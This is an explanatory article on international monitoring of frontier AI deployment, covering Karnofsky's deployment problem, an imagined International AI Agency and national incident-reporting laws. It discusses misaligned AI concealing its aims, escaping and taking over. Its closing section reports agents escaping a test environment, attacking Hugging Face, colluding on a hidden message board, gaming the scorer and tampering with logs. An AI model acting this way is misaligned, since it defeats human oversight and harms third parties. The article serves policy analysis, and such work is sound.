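# International monitoring of advanced AI deployment beyond national standards

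## The deployment problem and the step from national standards to international monitoring

International monitoring of advanced AI deployment means continually collecting information, across borders, about who is building and running the most capable AI systems and with what effects. Deploying a system means putting it to use, whether for the public, for selected customers or inside the company that built it. This last kind, called internal deployment, often happens before a public release or without one. Specialists call the most capable general-purpose systems at any given time frontier AI. The rules that bind frontier developers are mostly national standards, meaning safety requirements that one country, or one bloc such as the European Union, sets and enforces. International monitoring would look for the dangerous projects that these standards miss or cannot reach.

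One argument for international monitoring starts from the "deployment problem". Holden Karnofsky's *Nearcast based deployment problem analysis* (2022) defines this as the question of how and when to build and deploy powerful AI when nobody can be sure how safe it will be, or how close others are to deploying their own. Karnofsky co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and has worked full-time at the AI company Anthropic since January 2025. He wrote his main essays on deployment in 2022, before the leading companies had safety policies for frontier models and before today's frontier AI laws. The essays' description of the technology is badly out of date, but the argument has held up better because it depends on the incentives of developers and states and hardly at all on what the models of 2022 could do.

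### Action risk and inaction risk

The deployment problem is separate from the alignment problem, the technical problem of building AI that performs as its makers intend. A company that solved alignment for its own models would still share the world with companies that had not.

*How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (Karnofsky, 2022) illustrates the choice with an imaginary company, Magma, that has good reason to think it can build transformative AI within a year. Transformative AI is, roughly, AI that can automate everything people do to advance science and technology. Magma has six months to two years before anyone else is likely to deploy something comparable.

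Magma faces action risk if it uses its systems to make money or cure cancer, because training may have given them goals that nobody intended, and they may disempower people and take control of resources if they find a way. If Magma's leaders decide not to build anything so dangerous, they face inaction risk, because someone else, quite possibly someone less careful, may then build it and cause the catastrophe anyway.

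In theory, a developer should deploy an AI system when holding back is riskier than going ahead. Karnofsky (2022), in *Racing through a minefield*, concedes that this rule is hard to apply. A developer has to estimate how safe its own system is and how dangerous and imminent rival systems are, and it will be tempted to conclude that its own is safer. If it can't see what rivals are doing, it has to guess, and fear will make it more likely to rush. Monitoring could remove this bad reason for rushing by giving developers better information about rivals, though that information would not make any model safer.

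### The minefield

The essay's central comparison, which gives it its title, is a race through a minefield. Each racer hopes to be ahead of the others, but anyone who moves too fast can set off a mine big enough to endanger all of them. In ordinary commercial competition, by contrast, a reckless firm mostly ruins itself. A racer who stops is still in danger, because the others keep running and could set off a mine.

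The comparison rests on premises that a reader may reject. Karnofsky assumes that transformative AI could arrive this century, that it may acquire dangerous aims unless its builders make a significant extra effort to prevent this, and that such aims could be hard to detect. The comparison depends most on the third premise. Training that punishes bad behaviour may teach a system to conceal it until people can no longer intervene. A model could then be safe enough to sell, with a good record in everyday use, and still be dangerous once it had real power. Most developers would slow down out of self-preservation if the danger were obvious, but they can much more easily discount a danger that nobody can demonstrate when a large profit is at stake.

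Karnofsky divides the companies, government projects and others with a large say in how powerful AI is used into cautious actors, who take the risk of misaligned AI very seriously, and incautious actors, who do not. The hope is that the cautious actors together will always have the power to "contain" the incautious ones, by stopping them from deploying misaligned systems, stopping those systems from causing a catastrophe, or both. Containment may itself require powerful AI, so cautious actors who stopped developing AI altogether would probably lose this power. They have to develop AI fast enough to avoid being overpowered, but slowly enough to avoid causing a catastrophe themselves.

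This division is crude, because nearly every developer will count itself among the cautious, and Karnofsky leaves open who decides. He notes that the problem would remain even if a safe system took only about 10% more effort to build than a dangerous one, since many players could be building such systems and some might not make the extra effort.

He lists six kinds of response:

- Alignment: put more technical work into making AI systems safe than the market would reward.
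- Threat assessment: measure how dangerous AI systems are, and demonstrate the danger to other actors where it is real.
- Avoiding races: strike deals, anything from shared safety research to a merger, so that developers who would like to slow down can afford to.
- Selective information sharing: spread safety techniques widely, show evidence of dangerous capabilities only to some, and guard the models themselves against theft.
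- Global monitoring: build state-led efforts to find incautious projects anywhere in the world and stop them.
- Defensive deployment: hold systems back until they are safe, then use them urgently to limit the harm that other people's systems can do.

The six overlap. For instance, governments might use safe AI systems to look for dangerous projects, and rival developers might let each other's AI systems inspect their work, provided those systems pass on only what is relevant to risk.

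### From tests to treaties

Under ideal monitoring, cautious actors would learn of every case in which someone was building a dangerous system, knowingly or not, and could stop it. Karnofsky thinks a reliable version would remove most of the threat and a partial one would buy time. He describes one way of getting there:

1. Researchers develop reasonable tests for whether an AI system might be dangerous.
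2. The leading companies commit themselves not to build or deploy a system that is dangerous by those tests. His model is Google's 2018 promise not to design or deploy AI for weapons. Once a company has made such a promise, people inside it who would like to break it find that hard to do.
3. New AI companies come under soft pressure to promise the same, because a refusal puts off potential employees and investors.
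4. Governments write similar principles into regulation and into enforceable treaties.
5. States watch for dangerous projects, at home through regulation and abroad through intelligence operations if necessary.

The fifth step, unlike the earlier ones, does not depend on consent. Its precedent is nuclear monitoring. The United States watches other countries for signs of weapons programmes without asking their permission, and its possible responses range from threatened sanctions to cyberattacks and military strikes. Karnofsky suggests it could do something similar for any AI project that used huge amounts of compute and had volunteered nothing about its safety practices. (Compute is the processing done by AI chips, measured in operations, or FLOP, or in numbers of chips.) If the deployment of a dangerous system looked imminent, he would see this step as one of the main hopes left, even though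 governments would be acting on limited information. He imagines an International AI Agency doing part of the work. He also recognises that raising an alarm could backfire, because a government that hears how powerful the coming systems are may decide to deploy its own before its rivals do.

The early steps of Karnofsky's sequence have since been tried. In September 2023, Anthropic adopted a policy of the kind described in step 2, with safeguards that were to tighten as its models passed set levels of capability. The company reviewed the results in February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Pressure on other firms worked fairly well. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and a few governments later required developers to publish such documents, though government action in general had been slow. The tests worked less well. Anthropic's models passed most of the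 quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results were not enough to show that it was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, partly because more powerful models were out by the time such studies finished. The lack of conclusive tests is a fundamental problem for Karnofsky's sequence, because every later step depends on a test whose result other people will accept.

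The company promises also proved weaker than many had assumed. In the same month, Anthropic dropped its implied commitment to stop unilaterally if its safeguards fell short. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says that he led the change, that a voluntary pause was never a core goal of such policies, and that the old wording had wrongly suggested a binding promise. Several readers who replied were unpersuaded, and one argued that a commitment a company can rewrite whenever it likes is no commitment.

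### Why one strict country may not be enough

Anthropic's stated reason for the change applies to countries as much as to companies. Suppose countries A and B each have one leading developer, and the two developers are level. A passes a strict standard that forbids anyone to use a new model, even in-house, until an outside reviewer has accepted the evidence that it is safe. B has no such rule. Suppose also that each new generation of model takes a year to build with the previous generation's help, and that each review in A takes six months. A's developer finishes its first model at month 12 but may not use it until month 18, so it finishes its second at month 30 and may use that at month 36. B's developer can use its second model at month 24 and its third at month 36.

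Suppose B's third model turns out to be misaligned. In Karnofsky's account, free access to the internet might be enough for such a system to exploit security holes, copy itself and recruit human helpers. Borders do not prevent any of this, so people in A are as exposed as people in B. A's standard made its own models safer but not B's, and it left A with weaker AI systems for its defence. A's government can still require B's developer to meet the standard before selling in A, but that does not cover a model that the developer sells only elsewhere or keeps for its own use.

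The figures are invented, but Anthropic, a leading developer, has written the same worry into its own rules. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that if one company paused to put safeguards in place while others pressed on, the companies with the weakest protections "would set the pace" and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this has not yet happened. The argument is convenient for a company that wants to keep going, and Karnofsky, whose wife is Anthropic's president and one of its founders, has a large financial stake in the outcome. The argument may still be right, but readers should not accept it on the authority of the people making it.

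The severity of the two-country problem depends on how much the strict standard weakens A's position. If the reviews in A took two weeks, or if A's developer had started three years ahead, the standard would do little harm and B might well copy it. Anthropic's experience points the same way. It introduced its 2025 safeguards against help with chemical and biological weapons on its own and at reasonable cost, but the measures it expected to need for much more capable models would be harder to introduce that way. It cited a finding by the research organisation RAND that the strongest level of protection against theft by states was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. The two-country problem therefore grows more severe as safeguards become more burdensome, and the most dangerous systems probably need the burdensome ones.

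Whether monitoring would lead to a pact also depends on what B wants. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview from July 2025, Karnofsky rejects the common description of the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by racing whatever the other does, yet both would prefer joint restraint to a joint race. He says too many of the players do not believe in the risks or do not mind them, and would welcome a careful rival's withdrawal. Two governments in a prisoner's dilemma would have good reason to sign a pact if each could check that the other was keeping it, and monitoring would provide much of that ability. But if B's government thinks like the players Karnofsky describes, it will refuse even a pact with perfect inspections. Monitoring would then show A what B was doing, and A would need some form of pressure to change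 it. Karnofsky still holds that real assurance requires the same rules for everyone, backed by governments.

Covering only some countries recreates the problem on a larger scale. Karnofsky warned in an earlier report, which came up again in the replies to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that incomplete enforcement could put responsible actors at a disadvantage in a global race. A treaty that bound thirty countries but left out one with a leading developer would leave the thirty in roughly A's position. Anthropic asks governments to harmonise their rules, including the standard of evidence they demand, so that countries do not compete by lowering that standard. The company has also made some promises that apply only when it can be confident that its competitors are doing the same, so those promises have little value until someone can provide that confidence.

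### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

In Karnofsky's sketch, the cautious actors both learn of dangerous projects and stop them. These are separate tasks, monitoring and enforcement, and verification comes between them. Suppose A and B sign a pact to apply A's standard in both countries, and B's government regularly reports which data centres run frontier models and for whom. Collecting such information is monitoring. The facilities that B has disclosed are declared sites, and all others are undeclared. Verification means checking whether B's reports are true by methods that do not depend on trusting B. Enforcement means responding to a breach with measures such as fines, loss of trade or chips, sanctions or force.

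Any of the three can exist without the others. A spy agency monitors without a pact. Under a pact with superb inspectors but no penalties, A would learn that B was cheating, but B would face no consequences under the pact. Penalties without verification can discourage honest reporting, as happened with Anthropic's old policy. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from an AI policy research centre, explains that reaching a higher capability threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare that it had reached one. A country that reports on itself under threat of sanctions would have a stronger incentive of the same kind.

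Technically, monitoring deployment means observing inference, which is running a trained model to produce outputs. Inference requires chips and the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the system.

Chips are physical objects that fill buildings and draw electricity, so an outsider has some chance of finding them, but this does not show what they are computing. Karnofsky suggested chips that let other parties monitor their use, or even shut them down, with states or companies granting each other access by agreement. Model weights are far harder to track because they are data that a thief can copy. Some developers also publish their weights for anyone to download, and these open-weight models can run in places that monitors don't know about.

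A company that serves its model over the internet can also see which accounts send which requests, but an outside monitor sees only what the company passes on. An incident report is a notice to an authority or another state that an AI system has caused serious harm, or nearly did. These reports come only after the harm or near miss, and they would miss the system that Karnofsky worries about most, one that behaves well for as long as people could still stop it.

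Internal use is the least visible kind of deployment because it has no customers and no launch date. It may also be where danger first arises. Anthropic expects most near-term risk of AI sabotage to come from systems that AI companies use heavily themselves, because those systems could influence how their successors are trained and tamper with the evidence about their safety. The company now covers internal-only models in its published risk reports and plans to keep central logs of all critical development work. An inspector would want such records, but for now they are Anthropic's own account, which it publishes with some redactions and, in certain circumstances, submits to outside reviewers it chooses.

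## Karnofsky's imagined International AI Agency

Karnofsky's 2022 scenario includes an outside reviewer that the developers do not choose. He calls it the International AI Agency (IAIA), after the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The agency tracks every project that might produce transformative AI and censures the dangerous ones or gets them shut down. It also does work that suits a neutral body better than a company, such as passing safety methods between rivals.

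Karnofsky admits that the agency is more speculative than Magma, the leading company in the scenario, because nothing like it existed when he wrote. He also sets aside the policy, logistical and technical problems of monitoring, which he thought could be major. These limits make the scenario a poor plan for a real agency, but it is still a useful list of the jobs somebody would have to do.

### From private nonprofit to treaty body

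The agency could be anything from a private nonprofit to an international body backed by a treaty. A nonprofit can monitor only the companies that let it in. It can publish its findings but cannot compel anyone to do anything. A treaty body could have a legal right to inspect, at least in the countries that sign the treaty.

Consent can achieve more than one might expect. In his 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky recalls how animal welfare campaigners, with funding from Open Philanthropy, asked grocers and fast-food chains to pledge to use only cage-free eggs. Ten protesters could be enough to get a pledge, more companies followed after the first gave in, and he puts compliance at 50% or perhaps more. He suggests trying something similar with AI companies, but says the method works only because the measures are cheap for the companies. The agency would sometimes have to ask a developer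 to hold back its best model, which would be costly.

Even as a treaty body, Karnofsky's agency works mainly by persuasion, relying on informal legitimacy. It has attracted the best people, it argues its recommendations well, and governments expect to follow them by default. Karnofsky does not give it fixed triggers, under which a particular verified event would entitle or oblige it to take a set action.

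Other arrangements could give the agency's advice more weight. The US Congress could authorise the government in advance to act on the agency's recommendations, so that the president would not need a new law before responding to a warning. Companies that rent out compute could favour developers endorsed by the agency. The agency could also draw on chips that outsiders can monitor or shut down. Karnofsky compares deals between rivals over such chips to the Treaty on Open Skies, whose members let each other fly unarmed observation aircraft over their territory.

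With fixed triggers, an accused state would know the rules beforehand, and other governments would find it harder to ignore a violation. But it is hard to write a trigger that still makes sense a few years later, and Karnofsky has become more doubtful that people can. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he says that binding commitments are harder to get right than he had thought, and that in a field changing this fast they can hold people to measures that do little for safety. He was writing about a company's promises about its own conduct, though. Discretion is harder to defend in a body that judges others, because a state facing sanctions would want to know which rule it had broken.

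### Magma and the agency in three phases

The scenario has three phases with blurred boundaries. In Phase 1, Magma is close to building transformative AI, or has built it but cannot be confident enough that it is aligned. Magma works on alignment, protects its weights, looks for deals with competitors, and produces what Karnofsky calls public goods. These include demonstrations that a model will exploit security holes or manipulate its supervisors, and methods for preventing this.

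The agency's job in Phase 1 is to get every other project to behave like Magma. It tries to learn how close the projects are to transformative AI, which safety measures they take and how they test their models. It also watches for AI that at first only speeds up AI research, because that could soon lead to transformative AI. It shares Magma's public goods, runs training courses and helps companies make deals with one another.

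Phase 2 begins when Magma has a system that is both transformative and reliably aligned, while less careful developers may still deploy dangerous ones. The agency can now require any system above a certain capability to do as well in alignment tests as it would if its developer had used the best known methods, whoever invented them, so the standard would rise with the technology. The agency might also require companies and government departments to use advanced AI to search their software for security holes, and to fix what they find. It might make them accept "monitor AIs", which would look for misaligned systems and perhaps obstruct them. Magma could also use its products as a bargaining tool by selling them only in states that let the agency monitor AI projects and, if necessary, close them.

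Karnofsky gives several reasons why this could fail. Alignment methods that work on one generation of models may not work on the next. Careless developers may spend more than Magma and overtake it. Dangerous systems might also do catastrophic damage even if safe systems had several times their resources. The agency would then have to stop nearly every dangerous deployment.

In Phase 3, misaligned AI is no longer a serious threat anywhere, and the main danger comes from people who use obedient AI to seize power. If the agency's mandate went beyond misalignment, it might try to broker a peaceful, enforceable agreement on who governs which parts of the world. This would greatly change the purpose of a body that governments had accepted as a safety inspectorate.

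### Selective information sharing

In every phase, the agency handles information that could do harm in the wrong hands. The easy cases are safety advice, which should be shared widely, and model weights, which should be kept secure. Karnofsky calls much of the other information dual-use, and he would share it case by case, only with developers likely to make major efforts on safety.

Information about a model's dangers often reveals its capabilities too. Suppose Magma discovers that its new model can break into a well-defended bank's network without human help. Regulators need to know this, and so do other developers whose models may soon be able to do the same. But a competitor would also learn that such a model is possible and which ability to aim for. Magma could leave out how it trained the model and exactly what the model did, but outsiders would then have less reason to believe the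 warning.

Safety methods raise the same problem. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that this and similar methods were meant to make unintended behaviour less likely, and that they spread throughout the industry. Some people now argue that they were never really about safety, because they make models more useful and so easier to sell. An agency that shared such a method as a public good would also improve careless developers' products.

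Sharing of this kind requires a list of who counts as cautious. A nonprofit could draw up its own list, but a treaty body would have more trouble, because its members would expect equal treatment and a government left off the list might withdraw. The agency would also hold every leading developer's secrets, which would make it an attractive target for spies.

### One suspected project

To illustrate the agency's powers, suppose its staff notice that Basalt, a developer invented for this example, has acquired far more chips than its products need and has stopped publishing research. The agency's options come from Karnofsky's scenario.

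The agency first asks Basalt what it is building and how it tests its systems. If the agency is a nonprofit, Basalt can refuse, and the agency learns only that it refused. If the agency is a treaty body and Basalt's country is a member, inspectors may be able to visit and check. If Basalt gives vague answers, the agency offers help with safety testing and tries to arrange for Basalt to receive shares in Magma, so that Basalt benefits if Magma finishes first. If Basalt declines, the agency publicly withholds its endorsement. Some job applicants then go elsewhere, and cloud companies give Basalt the lowest priority for chips, though this hardly matters if Basalt owns its data centres.

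The agency then recommends that Basalt's own government penalise the company or shut the project down. It needs evidence to support this, but so far its only evidence is the chips and Basalt's silence. Full access to the model might not help much if the model was hiding its aims. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that investigators might find signs inside such a model that it was thinking about deception, but he doubted that the evidence would be really convincing if the model had never behaved badly.

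If Basalt's government backs its company, the agency is left with what Karnofsky calls drastic measures. It might recommend that governments around the world suppress the development or deployment of dangerous AI, or order them to if it had that authority. Governments could use means such as cyberattacks and a credible threat of military intervention. His precedents are the efforts to suppress nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and chlorofluorocarbons, the gases that damaged the ozone layer. The chlorofluorocarbon precedent is the least helpful because industry found substitutes and no government expected the gases to give it a military advantage.

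Advanced AI could help governments with all this by providing better surveillance or weapons. Karnofsky can also imagine Magma and the agency arguing for deploying a system that carried a real risk of catastrophic misalignment, because others were about to deploy worse ones. He calls this a true last resort and wants a high bar for it.

### Good actors and a long lead

Karnofsky assumes that Magma and the agency are both good actors, in conduct and intentions, and that each sees the other this way. He calls this set-up relatively rosy and chose it because it brings out many possible strategies. He says relations could be worse in practice, in which case Magma might stick to what it could do alone and the agency might come to treat Magma as an opponent.

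This assumption hides a serious conflict of interest. By Phase 2, the agency relies on Magma for detection tools, safety methods and the products that reward compliant states. If Magma cut corners, the agency would have to investigate its main supplier, possibly using that supplier's own AI. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that listeners should not simply trust people at AI companies, himself included, and should weigh their arguments and incentives. Outsiders can do that with a published argument, but an agency that depends on a company's private test results has much less information to judge by.

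Good intentions would not guarantee a good result either. In *Discussing how to align transformative AI if it's developed*, a joint piece that extends the Magma scenario, one author puts Magma's chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe caused by AI at 25% and the other puts it at 56%. They expected that doubling the effort to reduce AI risk would change the relative level of risk by only 3% and 0.4% respectively. These are personal judgements with wide ranges, but on either estimate the agency would be unwise to treat a system as safe just because a careful company had made it.

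Karnofsky also gives Magma a lead of six months to two years, and the lower end may be too short for the agency to do its work. If questioning Basalt, putting pressure on it, appealing to its government and assembling other governments took two months each, the agency would need eight months. A two-year lead would leave plenty of time, but with a six-month lead, Basalt might deploy its system before the other governments had agreed on anything. Magma could try to extend its lead by building still better AI, but it would then be rushing when it had most reason to be careful.

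The length of the lead is also part of a dispute about whether one country can manage the risk alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that the risks depend heavily on the choices of those who build AI and the societies that govern it. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, the forecaster Eli Lifland (2026) takes Amodei to imply that a slowdown within the United States could make the risks very small, though Amodei does not say so outright.

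Lifland disagrees, arguing that nobody is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people. Lifland therefore thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China. Lifland wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, followed by a determined attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei, in a passage Lifland quotes, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and insists that authoritarian states must not build AI first.

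If Lifland is right about the time required, even the longest lead in Karnofsky's scenario is too short. Monitoring would then require an agreement between rivals from the start, and an agency that one side saw as Magma's partner would be poorly suited to do the monitoring.

### Whether governments would listen

An agency that works by informal legitimacy needs governments that defer to expertise. Karnofsky has since written, in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that an early proposal he helped develop for company safety policies probably overestimated policymakers' willingness to treat AI as dangerous until proven safe. He also thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single "risk line" that AI would cross early enough for companies to avoid imposing serious risk, but late enough for calls for global action to have a realistic chance.

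Karnofsky sees the current period as a grey zone like the one Anthropic reached with its biology tests, and he expects it to last a long time. He thinks that if a company paused during this period to raise the alarm, people would probably see it as a false alarm. The agency would face the same difficulty with Basalt. It would have more standing than a company with products to sell, but its evidence might be no better.

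One reader raised a broader objection in the comments on the 2022 scenario. The reader feared that the world may lack the competence to run global monitoring, to get around competition laws that stop developers from agreeing not to race, or even to make the danger common knowledge. Some people conclude that AI had better go right early, while a single company still controls it. The reader thought this was the wrong attitude and was drawn instead to new institutions, such as prediction markets, where people bet on future events and governments could consult the odds. But the reader acknowledged that such reforms might take decades to mature and that advanced AI might arrive first.

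Karnofsky replied that better institutions were a good goal but not his focus. He agreed that the timing was a big problem. He also thought it very hard to find reforms that improve decisions in general, because their long-run effects depend on changing circumstances. He preferred to work out which specific measures would reduce the biggest risks, and then ask which institutional changes would help the world judge those measures and act on them. This is a sensible way to set priorities, but it doesn't answer the objection, because knowing exactly what the agency should do would not make a disorganised world able to run it.

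Karnofsky argues more convincingly elsewhere that survival may not depend on the agency. In *Success without dignity*, he concedes that his success stories need a leading developer and a standards-and-monitoring organisation to make many good choices. But he argues that humanity has a nontrivial chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the field working on the problem hardly grows. According to 80,000 Hours, by 2025 he put the chance of things going well at roughly 50% if humanity stayed reckless. That risk is still a strong reason to want a less reckless approach.

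### Capture and abuse

An agency strong enough to stop Basalt could also do great harm. A company might capture it and use it against competitors, or a group of states might use a safety alarm as a pretext for crippling a rival's industry. Fixed rules would make such abuse harder, but Karnofsky's agency has few. Another reader of the scenario warned that, well before transformative AI arrives, people might use AI tools to gain power over society and interfere with developers trying to build aligned systems. Those people would have a strong reason to capture an agency that could shut those developers down.

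Karnofsky has a similar worry. He told 80,000 Hours that his greatest concern about AI is concentration of power, in which AI systems or malicious people have more power than the rest of the world combined. Yet his drastic measures could give governments advanced surveillance and weapons, and in his Phase 3 a company such as Magma might help a beneficial coalition dominate world affairs.

The best reply in Karnofsky's scenario is that the agency need not hold much power. In its usual form it advises governments, which make the decisions, so anyone who captured it would still have to persuade them. Karnofsky also aims for a world in which safe technology is broadly available and the same governments keep ruling the same populations. Access to chips could be reciprocal, so a state that wanted to inspect other countries' data centres would have to open its own.

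But these limits weaken as the agency grows stronger. An agency that can give governments orders does not have to persuade them. Even an agency that only advises might ask governments to act on secret evidence they could not check, because it would share information selectively.

### Karnofsky's later views

Monitoring remained one of Karnofsky's priorities after 2022. In 80,000 Hours' interview *How AI could take over the world*, which predates his 2025 interview, "standards and monitoring" is one of the four parts of his plan, alongside alignment research, information security and a successful, careful AI developer. Since joining Anthropic, he has put more weight on safety measures that are easy enough for one company to adopt and others to copy. He argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that governments find it much easier to require what developers already do than something new.

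He is also sceptical of asking for much more than that now. He told 80,000 Hours that if Anthropic had campaigned for an AI licensing regime, it would have lost a great deal of credibility without getting one. He thinks a dramatic change in political will is most likely to come from new evidence or an incident that makes the risk concrete, and that further warnings might achieve little. These views suit his employer, which can adopt undemanding measures without falling behind. But in 2022, more than two years before he took the job, he had already advised against pushing for an actual regulator.

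Karnofsky still holds to the larger aim. In the same interview, he says that if everyone thought as he does, the world would probably pause AI development and require a very strong safety case before continuing. Anthropic itself has moved some way in this direction. CNA's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026) reports that the company said in June 2026 that a real pause would require major AI companies in several countries, especially the United States and China, to stop at the same time under rules that everyone could verify.

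In 2022, Karnofsky thought that work towards an agency to do the verifying should arguably have started already. He suggested beginning with methods for monitoring AI projects worldwide and for judging how dangerous a system is. He also wanted people to gain experience in collecting information from several AI companies at once and making it useful to both the companies and governments.

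## National reporting laws and the July 2026 Hugging Face break-in

Officials in Brussels, Sacramento and Beijing now collect safety information from several AI companies at once, which is part of what Karnofsky wanted people to practise in 2022. They also have legal powers, so a company that fails to report may have to pay a fine. But legislators wrote these laws to protect their own publics, and the laws differ on what a company must report and how soon. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little human direction) broke into the computers of another company, Hugging Face, during an internal test. The aftermath showed how much information the laws make companies disclose and how little of it reaches other countries.

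### The case for monitoring AI after release

*Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024) argues that governments should monitor AI after its release, as they already monitor medicines. Tests before release cannot find every danger, because a model may behave differently in a new setting, with a new tool such as a web browser, or when interacting with another AI system. After release, nobody has all the relevant information. The companies that host a model know which businesses use it, those businesses know what they use it for, and members of the public know what went wrong for them.

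Stein and Dunlop want governments to have data on who uses a model, how they use it, and what harm or near misses result. A regulator could then see, for example, that much of a country's critical industry had come to rely on one model, and supervise that model more strictly. There are precedents for sharing such commercially sensitive data, as credit card companies continuously supply anonymised payment data to Britain's Office for National Statistics.

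The evidence from other industries is encouraging but mixed. Accident investigations by transport safety boards have sharply reduced deaths, but only in high-income countries. Incident reporting in healthcare works best when standard corrective actions follow, which suggests that a report does little good unless the recipient can act on it. Privacy is also a serious objection, because a government that scanned people's chatbot conversations would limit political freedom. As a compromise, Stein and Dunlop mention monitoring usage only at businesses that run autonomous agents or work in high-risk industries.

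Companies used to report AI incidents only through voluntary programmes. Laws that have since taken effect make some incident reports compulsory, but they require much less reporting about how AI is used. A government may still not know which of its courts or power companies depend on a particular model.

### What developers must report

| | EU AI Act and code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | China |
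|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute | Developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train | Large developers of models above the Californian threshold | Providers of generative AI to the public in mainland China; under separate rules, network operators |
| Reportable incident | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights; under the code, serious cybersecurity breaches | Three kinds of actual harm, or a model's deception of its developer that shows greater catastrophic risk | Same definition as California | Illegal content or use; cybersecurity incidents above set levels of severity |
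| Deadline | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | No fixed period for content; one to four hours for most cybersecurity incidents |
| Internal deployment | Disputed, because the duty begins when a model goes on the market | Included, if the incident meets the definition | Included, on the same condition | Outside the AI rules; cybersecurity rules may apply |
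| Recipient | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | The state, through a new office in its Department of Financial Services | Cyberspace Administration of China and other authorities |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Fines under the Cybersecurity Law and other general laws |

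The EU's AI Act sets no number of days for reporting incidents involving general-purpose AI, but companies that sign its code of practice for such AI accept specific deadlines, summarised by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. A signatory must send its first report within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. It must then send updates every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. It must describe the chain of events, the model's part in them and the root cause. OpenAI has signed the whole code.

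California requires much less. Arnold and Llerena (2026) observe in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that existing state laws require little more than the date of an incident and a brief summary. California, New York and Illinois share a narrow definition of a "critical safety incident". Three of its four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage. The fourth requires no harm, but it applies only if a model deceives its own developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, does so outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour, and does so in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

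California also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, even if no incident has occurred. The text of the law, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, restricts access to these reports to staff with a specific need to know.

When New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, her office announced the 72-hour deadline, the penalties and an effective date of 1 January 2027. The law therefore imposed no duty on anyone in July 2026.

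China has no close counterpart to these laws. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, are mainly about content. Providers must report illegal content and illegal use by customers, and those whose public services could influence opinion must also undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration. The measures exclude systems that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in China. General cybersecurity rules, in force since November 2025, require much faster reporting. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to report a sufficiently serious incident, and most other operators have four. The duty falls on the operator of the affected network, so a company whose AI attacked someone else might not have to report it unless its own network was also affected.

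In Europe, the main change in 2026 was in enforcement. The duty to report serious incidents had applied to the most capable models since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. Since then, its AI Office has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models, order corrective measures and impose fines, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026), adopted less than two weeks before the powers began, sets out the procedure for such cases. The first major amendment to the Act took effect at about the same time, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), but the reporting duty remained. The enforcement unit started with 36 people, according to the technology news site The Next Web.

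In September 2025 the US Federal Communications Commission suggested that it might use its authority to override state AI laws, and California's attorney general and 23 others opposed the idea, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025). That December, President Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, and Arnold and Llerena still treated the state reporting laws as valid in July 2026.

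### The break-in

Hugging Face is a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that it did not intend to release. It had switched off some of their usual safeguards to get an accurate result. The models were supposed to stay in an environment cut off from the internet. According to OpenAI, they began to get out on 8 July and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July while trying to solve the test.

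OpenAI let two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research investigate on its premises for six days. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), mainly covers the week of 7 to 13 July. That week, according to the report, about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents used an unauthorised message board. Within four hours, the agents found a way to cheat on the whole test. They then worked together for days to make the scoring system accept their cheating, and tried to tamper with logs.

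About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, according to California's later complaint. The intruders reached five customer datasets, but Hugging Face found no effect on other models, datasets or applications its customers use. The break-in did little damage and matters more as evidence that a company can lose control of a model its government may not know exists.

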